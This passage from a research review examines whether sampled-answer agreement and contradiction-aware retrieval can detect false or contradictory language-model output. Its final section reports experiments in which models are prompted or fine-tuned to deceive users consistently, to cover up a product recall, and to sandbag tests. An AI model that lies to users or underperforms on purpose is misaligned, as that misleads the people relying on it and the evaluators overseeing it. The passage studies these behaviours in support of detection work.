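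The new scores need to be combined with cosine similarity. On ArguAna, sparsity alone scored 0.561, less than cosine alone. MOLDCAST's clash alone scored at most 0.057 on any benchmark, even when it was used only to reorder the 1,000 passages that cosine had selected, because it ranked unrelated passages first. A high clash is therefore evidence of contradiction only when the texts are already known to be about the same thing.

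SparseCL's separation was also much weaker on sentences written by people. On the photo captions that Bowman and colleagues collected, its average sparsity after training was 0.376 for contradictions, 0.347 for entailments and 0.228 for unrelated pairs. The untrained model's average cosines were 0.546 for contradictions, 0.769 for entailments and 0.376 for unrelated pairs. Contradictions had lower cosine similarity than entailments, but many of the contradicting captions describe a quite different scene, and unrelated pairs had even lower similarity.

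Xu and colleagues also used SparseCL to remove contradictory passages they had planted in a collection. On HotpotQA, the share of planted passages among the top ten search results fell from 44% to 2%. They had to supply a trusted version of each original passage, because the score can be used to detect that two passages conflict but not to tell which one is right.

### Recognising contradictions by their style

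Banerjee and Usbeck read the passages with the most extreme values in individual slots and found a problem with these benchmarks: some slots tracked features that a reader could spot without seeing the query. One slot ranked passages by how much negation or denial they contained. Another separated GPT-4's contradictions from accurate descriptions, apparently by features such as placeholder names ("John Doe", "Jane Smith") and deflating claims ("remained obscure"). Without the query, the best single slot in the passages' stored vectors separated contradictions from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.86 on ArguAna, 0.91 on MSMARCO and 0.99 on HotpotQA.

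The samples that Xu and colleagues print make this plausible. In one, GPT-4 turned a profile of Primary Wave Entertainment into one of "Secondary Echo Entertainment", a company that lacks every capability the first one has. Few real company profiles read like that. The new passage also doesn't strictly contradict the original, because it describes a company with a different name.

To measure how much the style mattered, Banerjee and Usbeck ran a query-free control. They replaced each query's learned vector with the average over all test queries and left the cosine part unchanged. Cosine could still find passages on the right topic, but the learned part of the score no longer depended on the query's content. On MSMARCO, MOLDCAST's score fell only from 0.927 to 0.859, and its gain over cosine fell from 0.327 to 0.259, or 79% of the original. Across the three benchmarks, MOLDCAST kept 79% to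 95% of its gain. SparseCL kept 79% on ArguAna, 63% on HotpotQA and 28% on MSMARCO.

A system could therefore have gained most of the improvement without checking whether the passage disagreed with the query. On the generated benchmarks, cosine can find the rewrites of the right passage, and style can then pick out the ones that GPT-4 wrote as contradictions. The methods may still be able to compare two texts, despite the control result. Changing a single fact in a passage raised MOLDCAST's clash 7 times as much as deleting an article such as "the" on ArguAna, and 80 to 110 times as much on the other two.

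Xu and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They left the original passages out of the collections because GPT-4's writing is easy to distinguish from a person's, but this did not remove differences between GPT-4's paraphrases and its contradictions.

Researchers in natural language inference had found the same problem years earlier. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that predicted the labels well from the second sentence alone, because people who write contradictions tend to use words such as "not". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that such a task should depend on both texts.

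Text from language models can make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that Bowman and colleagues had given to people. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the correct label from three options 86% to 96% of the time when models had written the sentences, compared with 72% when people had. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions.

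### Contradictions from Wikipedia revisions

A fairer benchmark needs contradictions that look no different from other passages. Banerjee and Usbeck built one from VitaminC, a dataset compiled from Wikipedia edits and introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021). Each edit changes a fact in a sentence, so that one version supports a claim and the other contradicts it. In one example, the old sentence states that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and the new one calls this a superstition.

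Banerjee and Usbeck put both versions into the collection, then paraphrased each by machine-translating it into German and back. Each paraphrase serves as a query that must retrieve the other version, while the version it paraphrases is the tempting wrong answer. Every stored sentence is thus the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a retriever that favors certain passages regardless of the query can answer at most one query in each pair correctly.

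The test has 3,932 queries and a collection of 41,888 sentences. The second column of results gives the share of queries for which the contradicting sentence scored above the agreeing one:

| Score | NDCG@10 | Contradiction ranked above agreeing sentence | The same, without the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.535 | 1.2% | – |
| SparseCL | 0.569 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| MOLDCAST | 0.621 | 39.9% | 12.5% |

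Cosine can score 0.535 while nearly always preferring the wrong sentence, because each query has only one correct answer and ranking it second still scores 0.63. MOLDCAST keeps some accuracy without the query because cosine sometimes rates the two sentences almost equally, and a fixed preference can then produce the right answer for one of the two queries. After subtracting the query-free results, Banerjee and Usbeck put the gain from comparing the texts at 27.4 percentage points for MOLDCAST and 10.7 for SparseCL.

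MOLDCAST is still wrong more often than right, while choosing between the two sentences at random would be right 50% of the time. The cosine part lowers its accuracy by favouring the agreeing sentence. A larger α would probably make it choose the contradicting sentence more often, but it would also bring in unrelated sentences.

The 1.2% is a failure at retrieval, but it also gives some support to the idea that contradictions lower agreement, because the contradicting sentence was less similar to the query than the agreeing one about 99% of the time. The design makes this likely, since the query differs from the agreeing sentence by a rewording and from the contradicting one by the same rewording plus a changed fact. So a changed fact lowers the cosine when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case with sampled answers.

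Banerjee and Usbeck retrained SparseCL in the same way on its own HotpotQA data and reproduced the original result, so poor training doesn't explain its failure on the Wikipedia sentences. On those sentences, its median sparsity was 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for agreeing sentences, about the level of random noise. They attribute this to the query being a paraphrase, which differs from both sentences in many words, so one changed fact hardly affects how concentrated the difference is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the HotpotQA queries are paraphrases too. GPT-4's contradictions in the HotpotQA data often change several facts at once, and their style may account for some of the embedding entries that differ.

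The new benchmark also has flaws. Schuster and colleagues note that its real edits mostly concern facts that change over time or are prone to correction. If an editor updates a count of disease cases, both versions may have been true when written. The German translation may have altered some meanings, because the automatic filter checked only numbers and capitalised words.

### What the slots learned

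The slots did not divide up the work as intended. In the trained models, every slot takes a definite value for every passage, even when the passage contains nothing relevant to that slot. This is probably why the clash alone ranks unrelated passages first, since the soup recipe has values that can differ from the town's. The 16 slots were also near copies of one another. Switching off any one of them lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and a model with only two slots of eight numbers did just as well, at 39.6%.

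What the copies hold is mainly a fingerprint of the numbers in a sentence. To test this, Banerjee and Usbeck wrote five sentences with a gap for a number, including one about a town's population and one about a team's wins. They filled each gap with every number from 1 to 100, once in digits and once in words. They then compared clashes with the average clash between different numbers:

| Pair | Clash relative to different numbers |
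|---|---|
| The same number in two different templates | about 5% |
| A number as a word and as digits ("six" and "6") | about 50% |
| Numbers with the same last digit (6 and 16) | about 75% |

The size of the difference between two numbers had no effect. The model places 6 no closer to 7 than to 90, so it rates "about 1,200" and "1,250" as just as contradictory as "1,200" and "9,000".

The benchmark mostly tests this skill, since 61% of its test queries involve a changed number and only 1% involve an added or removed negation. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) finds that about 47% of the real edits in VitaminC change a number.

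A number fingerprint could still be useful for comparing sampled answers. It would detect the difference between 476 and 1453 even if the rest of the wording varied, which ordinary cosine similarity does poorly. But it would probably also detect a difference between an answer that gives only the year 476 and one that adds the emperor's age, although both can be true. It would also miss disagreements that don't involve numbers, such as whether a bridge is safe.

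### Asking for the opposing side

Another approach keeps cosine similarity but states the desired relation in the query. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, joined each claim to an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting" or "Find statements rejecting". Before fine-tuning, the instruction had little effect on what the embedding models retrieved. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments reduced this to 2%.

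The training also made the model worse at staying on topic. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the requested side but on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues partly fixed this by also training on off-topic examples and on opposing arguments written in nearly the same words.

Each argument in this test is right for one instruction and wrong for the other, so a fixed preference for certain passages can't explain the result. A model could still do well by matching the word "rejecting" with arguments that merely sound negative, which would be a subtler version of the same shortcut.

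Reading the two texts together did not solve the problem by itself. Sparacino and colleagues added a standard reranker, which takes the query and the argument as one input, but the wrong-side share fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. Applying the reranker after the fine-tuned embedding model raised the share from 2% to 35.3%. Joint models also need suitable training. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier that reads a claim and its evidence together, and it changed its verdict in 56% of cases where an edit to the evidence called for it. Adding VitaminC's edits to the training data raised this to 86%.

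## Sampling studies: what low agreement predicts and what it misses

Most researchers who compare a language model's sampled answers test whether the answers tend to be false when they differ widely from one another. They rarely check whether the answers contradict each other. In many settings, widely differing answers do tend to be false, and this is the best evidence that agreement scores are useful.

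### Why guesses spread out

When a model has learned a fact well, it gives that fact most of the probability, so most samples state it. When it hasn't, it usually answers anyway, and many false answers may have similar probabilities. Suppose a model puts 95% of its probability on the right birth year for a famous politician, but spreads its probability evenly over ten years for an obscure singer. Five samples will all give the right year for the politician about 77% of the time, but they will all give the same year for the singer only once in 10,000 times.

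The same pattern appears in examples from *Semantic Volume* (2025), which prints questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA with five extra sampled answers for each. The samples all mean the same thing where the model was right and differ widely where it was wrong. But these questions had the lowest and highest scores in the whole collection, so they don't show how often the pattern holds.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales), published in 2023, the same year as semantic entropy, checks whether other samples from the model support or contradict its main answer. Later methods mostly change how the answers are compared. All of these methods rely on false answers being guesses that vary between samples, so they miss falsehoods the model has learned, which repeat just as facts do.

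### Long answers about people, books and trivia

The most detailed evidence for embeddings comes from the study of the semantic isotropy score, which Bhardwaj and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They had three language models write answers of about 500 words on each of 182 people from a biography benchmark and 1,000 subjects from TriviaQA. Each model wrote ten answers per person and up to twenty per trivia subject, for a total of about 65,450. Two of the models also wrote answers on 509 books.

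GPT-4.1 Mini then split each answer into statements and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia article. A subject's factuality is the share of statements marked true, averaged over all answers about it. Statements that were only partly right or that the article didn't mention counted as false. When GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek relabelled samples of the book and biography answers, their majority labels matched the original ones 76% to 91% of the time.

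Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts factuality from the isotropy score, and reported how much of the variation between subjects the line explains. The table gives this share (R²) for two of their thirteen embedding models, next to the best result from any of the older scores they tested:

| Subjects | Model that wrote the answers | Isotropy with Nomic v1 | Isotropy with Qwen3 8B | Best older score |
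|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Biographies | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Biographies | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Books | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Books | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

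With Nomic v1, the isotropy score outperforms every older score in all eight rows, though by only 0.01 in one, and it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained in every row. The choice of embedding model also matters more than Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. With Qwen3 8B, the score explains none of the variation in Llama's trivia answers and does worse than an older score on Phi's, although they write that it performs best with every embedding model.

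Semantic entropy explained at most 16% of the variation in any row. The test was hard for semantic entropy because it grouped whole 500-word answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues first split long answers into claims.

The advantage on biographies also appears with a second labelling method. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with FactScore, an older procedure that breaks a biography into about 100 small facts instead of 28 longer statements. With the best embedding model for each generator, the isotropy score explained 75% of the variation for Llama, 67% for Phi and 61% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The best older score, LUQ-Atomic, explained 66%, 37% and 19%.

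They also tested how well the score separated subjects for which more than 50% of statements were true on average from the rest. The AUROC reached about 0.95 for Phi's answers about books and 0.90 for Llama's biographies. These figures are compatible with the moderate ones in the table, since telling two groups apart is easier than predicting an exact share. Six to eight answers per subject gave nearly the same result as ten.

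This is good evidence that spread predicts unsupported content, but not much evidence about contradiction, because nobody labelled which answers contradicted each other. The labels may also exaggerate the link slightly. If a model adds a different true detail to each answer and none of those details appear in Wikipedia, the answers spread out and are labelled less factual, even though nothing in them is false.

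The score may partly reflect how well known a subject is. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, answers about Nelson Mandela were mostly accurate and close together, while answers about the singer Adam Faith were neither. Knowing that a model is unreliable on Adam Faith is useful, but it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. To find that out, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend checking individual claims.

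### Short answers and other tasks

For short answers, embeddings do about as well as NLI models. Sankalpana and colleagues tested their score, EGKE, in 30 settings (six language models on each of five question collections). They drew ten answers to each of 400 questions per collection. EGKE had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, at 0.793, ahead of Kernel Language Entropy. Compared setting by setting, it largely tied with semantic entropy.

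The conditions suited agreement scores. In four of the five collections, Sankalpana and colleagues withheld any passage that would have helped the model answer, as earlier work had done to create enough uncertainty to measure. They also limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as errors that change from sample to sample. All six language models date from 2023.

*OpenHalDet* (2026) gives a less favourable picture. Its authors ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same generated answers for every detector and five extra samples for those that need them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or false. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering:

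| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT with token embeddings | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity of a single answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best classifier on internal activations | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

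Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave to the words it wrote. It needs one answer instead of six, and it matched or beat all four agreement scores. Classifiers trained on internal activations did better still, although choosing the best of several classifiers for each model slightly inflates their results. Someone who can see only the text can't use either method, so agreement is one of their few options. Agreement usually worked better than asking the model how confident it was.

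No detector in *OpenHalDet* embeds whole answers with a separate model, so the benchmark doesn't directly test the isotropy score or EGKE. It does show that detector performance varies widely by task. For Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model had an AUROC of 0.81 on school mathematics but 0.64 on summaries. Semantic entropy was close to guessing on summaries for all four models, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56.

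Small samples also make scores noisy. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked who sang "Thriller". The model assigns a total probability of 0.58 to Michael Jackson, across two spellings, and 0.34 to Prince. Yet the answer is Prince in three of the five samples, so the correct answer appears to be less likely than the wrong one. With these probabilities, Michael Jackson will be the answer in at most two of five samples about 35% of the time.

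Drawing more samples has limited benefit because many of them repeat. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and found that 30% to 50% of the samples were duplicates when the answers were only a few tokens long. They propose using a search procedure to list the model's most probable answers and weighting each by its probability. This makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't help when the model assigns most of the probability to a wrong answer.

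### Errors that repeat

In another example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model has to name the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne. It assigns Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Melbourne 0.07, and all five samples name Canberra. At that probability, five samples will all name Canberra 59% of the time, and any agreement score will then rate the wrong answer as highly as it could rate the right one.

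*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors. The model first answers by always choosing the most probable next token. If that answer is wrong and all fifteen random samples mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses as its leading example a question that a model answers wrongly five times in the same way, giving a semantic entropy of 0. Ma and colleagues report that nearly half of such unanimous sets are wrong in some datasets. They tested two language models on both a Chinese question collection and TriviaQA. Unanimous sets all have an entropy of 0, and when scores are tied, one of the reported accuracy measures equals the share of correct answers. That measure implies that about 44%, 25%, 23% and 14% of the unanimous sets were wrong in the four tests.

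Semantic entropy gives all of these unanimous sets the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.50. Ma and colleagues instead use the raw scores that the language model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between the raw scores and discards their overall size, which may reflect how much the model learned about a subject in training. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the unanimous sets. This modest result shows that the raw scores contain some information about errors even when the answers all agree.

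Common misconceptions are an obvious source of repeated errors. The benchmark TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite them, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared semantic entropy on these questions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations:

| Language model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
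|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The comparison favours the probes because the two methods do somewhat different jobs. A probe learns from labelled examples and scores an answer that the researchers supply. Semantic entropy uses no labels and depends only on the question, so it can't rank a question's correct answer above its incorrect one. Cho and colleagues say they haven't tested their probes on answers the models write themselves.

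The probes also don't always work on collections they weren't trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other collections, the average AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the language model. Training on several collections raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

The gap in performance between output-based and activation-based detectors is also specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as that of a detector based on internal activations. On TruthfulQA, the same method scored 0.48, against 0.93 for the internal detector. They argue that the model states misconceptions confidently, so anything computed from its outputs measures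 how confidently it states an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

An invented claim can also make later ones more consistent. If a biography includes an Oxford degree that never existed, the next sentences may add a matching college and tutor. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a model's uncertainty jumps at the first invented claim and falls by half within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model lasts several times longer.

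Chakrabarti then measured semantic entropy on claims that a web check had failed to support, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run of unsupported ones. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 against 2,858). The averages cover only unsupported claims, so they don't show how well semantic entropy separates these from supported ones. A score that compares complete, independent answers may be less affected, because each new answer starts without the earlier unsupported claim.

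Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say their score gives no information about errors that stay the same across samples. In an appendix, they also expect it to fail when false answers contradict each other so directly that their embeddings point in opposite directions, because the score treats opposite directions like agreement. They consider such cases extremely rare in long answers. If so, contradictions of this kind explain little of the score's success on long answers.

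They also exclude adversarial use. If someone has deliberately trained a model on false material, consistent answers show only that the model reproduces what it learned. Their results therefore don't support using the score on a model that may be misleading its users.

Bhardwaj and colleagues got their weakest result, an R² of at most 0.14, from GPT-4.1 Mini on TriviaQA. Its isotropy scores were low and close together, whether or not the content was accurate. To find out why, they had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 Mini's answers with those of the other two models on 50 subjects that all three handled badly. GPT-4.1's summary describes GPT-4.1 Mini's writing as formal and structured, and Llama's as more informal and uneven. It also credits GPT-4.1 Mini with "high factual accuracy", although at most a third of the statements on the chosen subjects were true, so the polished style apparently distorted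 GPT-4.1's judgment as well as the isotropy scores.

A uniform style can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's biographies gave some of the best results in the study. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that ambiguous names among the trivia subjects, or peculiarities of the model's training, also contributed.

### What lowers agreement when nothing conflicts

The opposite failure occurs when answers differ but are all acceptable. If five samples name the Loire, the Seine, the Rhône, the Garonne and the Dordogne as a river in France, semantic entropy is as high as it can be, although every answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that all the uncertainty scores it tested rise when a question has several valid answers. This makes correct answers harder to tell from wrong ones, even for good models, since a model that can name many French rivers should vary its answers.

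True answers can also differ in how specific they are. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Semantic entropy puts these in separate groups, as it did with the year and the full date. Ten answers split evenly between the two have an entropy of 0.69, the same as if half had said the 1920s and half the 1930s.

*Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong. The models tended to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question instead of switching between readings, which would have scattered their answers. For example, a model asked when the Roman Empire fell may answer 476 every time and never mention the Eastern Empire. Ambiguity may therefore cause fewer false alarms than one might expect, but high agreement doesn't show that a question has only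 one meaning.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding information about a question's ambiguity to an uncertainty score helps to predict errors, because the score mixes the model's ignorance with the vagueness of the question. The method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *Semantic Volume* instead generates expanded versions of the question and measures how far they spread. In its examples, these versions differed widely for ambiguous questions and were nearly alike for clear ones.

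Scores based on grouping answers by meaning vary strongly with answer length. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups when Llama 3.1 8B answered SQuAD questions. Longer answers contain more details that can split a group. Harder questions may also get longer answers, so length may not explain the whole correlation. When every answer forms its own group, the version of semantic entropy that uses only the number of answers in each group gives the same value for every such question.

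The isotropy score seems less sensitive to length, at least when all the answers are about equally long. Bhardwaj and colleagues cut long answers to several lengths between about 125 and 1,000 words, and for most embedding models the score predicted factuality about equally well at each length. They didn't test sets that mix short and long answers.

There is less evidence about style. The comparison with GPT-4.1 Mini suggests that tone and structure affect embeddings. If so, a model that writes an essay one time and a bulleted list the next will look less consistent even if the facts are the same. But Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't vary style while keeping content fixed, so their study doesn't show how large this effect is.

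Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose seven of ten samples correctly name the author of an obscure novel and three read "I don't know." The three refusals don't contradict the other seven answers, but the semantic entropy is 0.61, the same as if all three had named the same wrong author. If all ten samples were refusals, the entropy would be 0. *OpenHalDet* removes refusals before computing its results, so its figures don't show how often such mixtures cause false alarms. A deployed check would have to handle these mixtures, for example by counting refusals separately.

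### How people judge consistency

Most studies test whether agreement scores predict factual errors. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Consistency* that consistency is a separate property and that people's judgments should define it. They drew ten answers to each of 100 prompts from three small language models. Half the prompts were questions about short stories from the CoQA collection, and half came from real chatbot conversations. Then 2,976 people rated how similar in meaning pairs of answers were, on a six-point scale.

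An embedding score matched these ratings better than any other existing measure. It averages an answer's similarity to the other nine, using an older embedding model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.80, higher than that of semantic entropy or of measures based on shared words. Wu and colleagues consider this correlation too low for the score to replace human judgment. However, the raters agreed with each other only moderately, so no automatic score could have matched them perfectly.

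The measures did worse on the prompts that most resemble ordinary use. For pairs of answers from Llama, the correlation between embedding similarity and people's ratings was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the real prompts. For Gemma it fell from 0.82 to 0.68, and for Mistral it was low on both, at 0.53 and 0.51. People also rated answers to the real prompts about one point lower for similarity. Wu and colleagues contrast a question about where the first modern Olympic Games took place, which has one answer, with a question about how language models can help people in daily life, which has many.

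A method that needs no extra samples did about as well as the embedding score. Wu and colleagues combined 16 statistics of the token probabilities in a single answer and fitted the combination to some of the human ratings. For whole prompts, its correlation with the remaining ratings was 0.82, and the embedding score's was 0.81.

The participants rated how similar the answers were in meaning, not whether they could both be true. Two sensible suggestions for using a language model can be very different and still compatible. A statement and its negation contradict each other even though they share most of their content. The study therefore supports using embeddings to measure how similar answers seem to people, but it doesn't show how well embeddings detect contradictions.

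### Acting on a low agreement score

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using their score to decide which prompts should get a resource-intensive check of each claim. For a rough estimate of how well this could work, suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that the score has an AUROC of 0.74, the best result for an agreement score in the question-answering table from *OpenHalDet*. A threshold that flags 90 of the 900 right answers (10%) would then flag about 36 of the 100 wrong ones.

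About 29% of the 126 flagged answers are wrong, nearly three times the share in a random selection, so flagging saves a reviewer effort. But 64 of the 100 errors are among the unflagged answers, so letting prompts with high agreement pass with little checking is riskier. The reviewer also still has to read the samples for each flagged answer side by side to find out whether they conflict, give different true details or include a refusal.

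## Experiments with deceptive models

A model that is guessing gives scattered samples because it has no settled answer, but when a model knows the answer and lies, the scatter depends on how many different lies would serve its purpose. If a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but is prompted to answer incorrectly, ten samples might name several cities, since Sydney, Melbourne or Perth would do. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that leaves much less choice. The model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and its manager wants customers to hear about a packaging defect instead. Only the packaging story would satisfy the manager, so ten samples would probably all give it.

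A direct test would be to sample many answers from a model known to be lying, embed them, and compare their spread with that of honest answers to the same questions. None of the studies cited here reports this measurement. Some record whether a model maintains a lie when questioned again, or how predictable its output becomes when it deceives, and these results are the closest substitute.

### How much lies vary

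In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) instructed five models to deceive the user and keep their story consistent. The 600 questions covered trivia, translation and mathematics. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong but the same model answered correctly without the instruction. After each deceptive answer, the model completed an unrelated task and then answered a follow-up question, which paraphrased the original question for trivia and built on the false answer for the other subjects. If the model deceived again, the researchers used another language model and their own manual checks to judge whether the second falsehood was consistent with the first.

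| Model | First answers that deceived | Deceived again in the follow-up | Second falsehood fitted the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 309 | 226 (73%) | 198 (88%) |
| o1 | 383 | 349 (91%) | 263 (75%) |
| o1-preview | 178 | 83 (47%) | 50 (60%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 543 | 46 (8%) | 24 (52%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 463 | 34 (7%) | 16 (47%) |

The last column understates the difference between the models because it leaves out every case in which the model stopped deceiving. GPT-4o followed 64% of its first falsehoods with a matching one, while Gemini did so for only 3%. Comparing Gemini's two answers would therefore usually have revealed a conflict, whereas GPT-4o and o1 were mostly consistent.

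The model answered these follow-ups later in the same conversation, where it could see its earlier claims, and the prompt had told it to be consistent. An agreement score instead compares separately sampled answers to the first question. Llama deceived on 98% of first questions, so nearly all of its samples would probably be false, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would contain the same falsehood.

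In another experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers on one subject and right answers on all others. GPT-4o mini then gave deceptive answers to 92% of questions on the chosen subject and 5% of the others. The false training answers were always of the same type as the true ones. For example, one dated Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" to 1979 instead of 1975. Such a change would hardly alter an answer's embedding. The researchers suggest that future work compare the embeddings of true and misleading answers, with high similarity taken as a sign that a lie is believable. On that view, dangerous lies have embeddings close to those of true answers, so high similarity is poor evidence that an answer is true.

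Token-level measurements don't change in a consistent direction either. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave three models a neutral instruction and three instructions to answer falsely: plainly, in a way that appears honest, or with maximum certainty. They averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each response. Comparing each instruction to answer falsely with the neutral one, on three sets of prompts, gives nine comparisons per model. For GPT-OSS-20B, entropy rose in all nine, by 0.09 to 0.23 nats from 0.76 to 0.90 under the neutral instruction. For Qwen3-32B, it fell in all six comparisons on two of the prompt sets, once by only 0.003, and rose in all three on the other set. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it changed by less than 0.09 in every comparison.

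Token entropy is only loosely related to agreement, because a model can tell the same lie in many different words. The averages also cover both the model's reasoning and its final answer. Still, if lying generally made models less certain of what to write next, the effect should have appeared in all three models.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is one form of deception that can make answers more uniform. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Each model answered them once normally and once with an instruction to underperform. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, largely by favouring one part of the list, and its accuracy fell from 38% to 22%. Option E made up 51% of its choices, and the entropy of its letter choices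 fell from 0.972 to 0.681, on a scale where 1 means equal use of all ten letters.

When the options were rotated so that each letter stood for different content, Llama chose letters in almost the same pattern as before. It got 72% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, so it was evidently not identifying the correct answer in order to avoid it.

But this uniformity is across 2,000 different questions, and "E" stands for a different claim in each, so it is little evidence of how much repeated answers to one question vary. Cacioli sampled five answers per question under the instruction to underperform, and the most common letter accounted for 47% of the five on average. There is no matching figure for honest answers, so the experiment doesn't show which kind varies more. Cacioli also expects that a more sophisticated model, which chose its wrong answers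 by their content, would show no pattern in the letters.

Together, these results suggest that the effect of deception on consistency depends on the model and the kind of lie. This is a problem for using an agreement score to detect deception, because setting a threshold requires knowing whether lies will score above or below it.

### Comparing an answer with evidence of belief

Researchers who study lying mostly look for a mismatch between a model's statement and some other sign of what it believes. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu and colleagues do this with pairs of puzzles, and without giving the model any reason to lie. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom, in random order, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the answer is no. The model answers the full question and then, in the same conversation, a simpler one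 about a shorter stretch of the chain that contains the same gap. The simpler answer serves as evidence of belief. The test produces two scores:

δ = share of broken chains where the model gets the full question wrong and the simpler one right

ρ = log [ P(correct when the chain is complete) / P(correct when the chain is broken) ]

A high δ is supposed to show that the model states something it doesn't believe. A ρ far from 0 is supposed to show that it consistently favors one kind of falsehood, such as inventing links. The researchers also ask every question in a reversed form ("cannot contact") and combine the results to cancel out any bias toward answering "yes". They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

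A model that relies on a bad shortcut could get the same high scores on ρ and δ without lying. Suppose a model skims a list of 80 names and assumes in 90% of cases that the chain is complete. It gets 90% of the complete chains right and 10% of the broken ones, so ρ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. If it then solves 80% of the simpler questions, δ is about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

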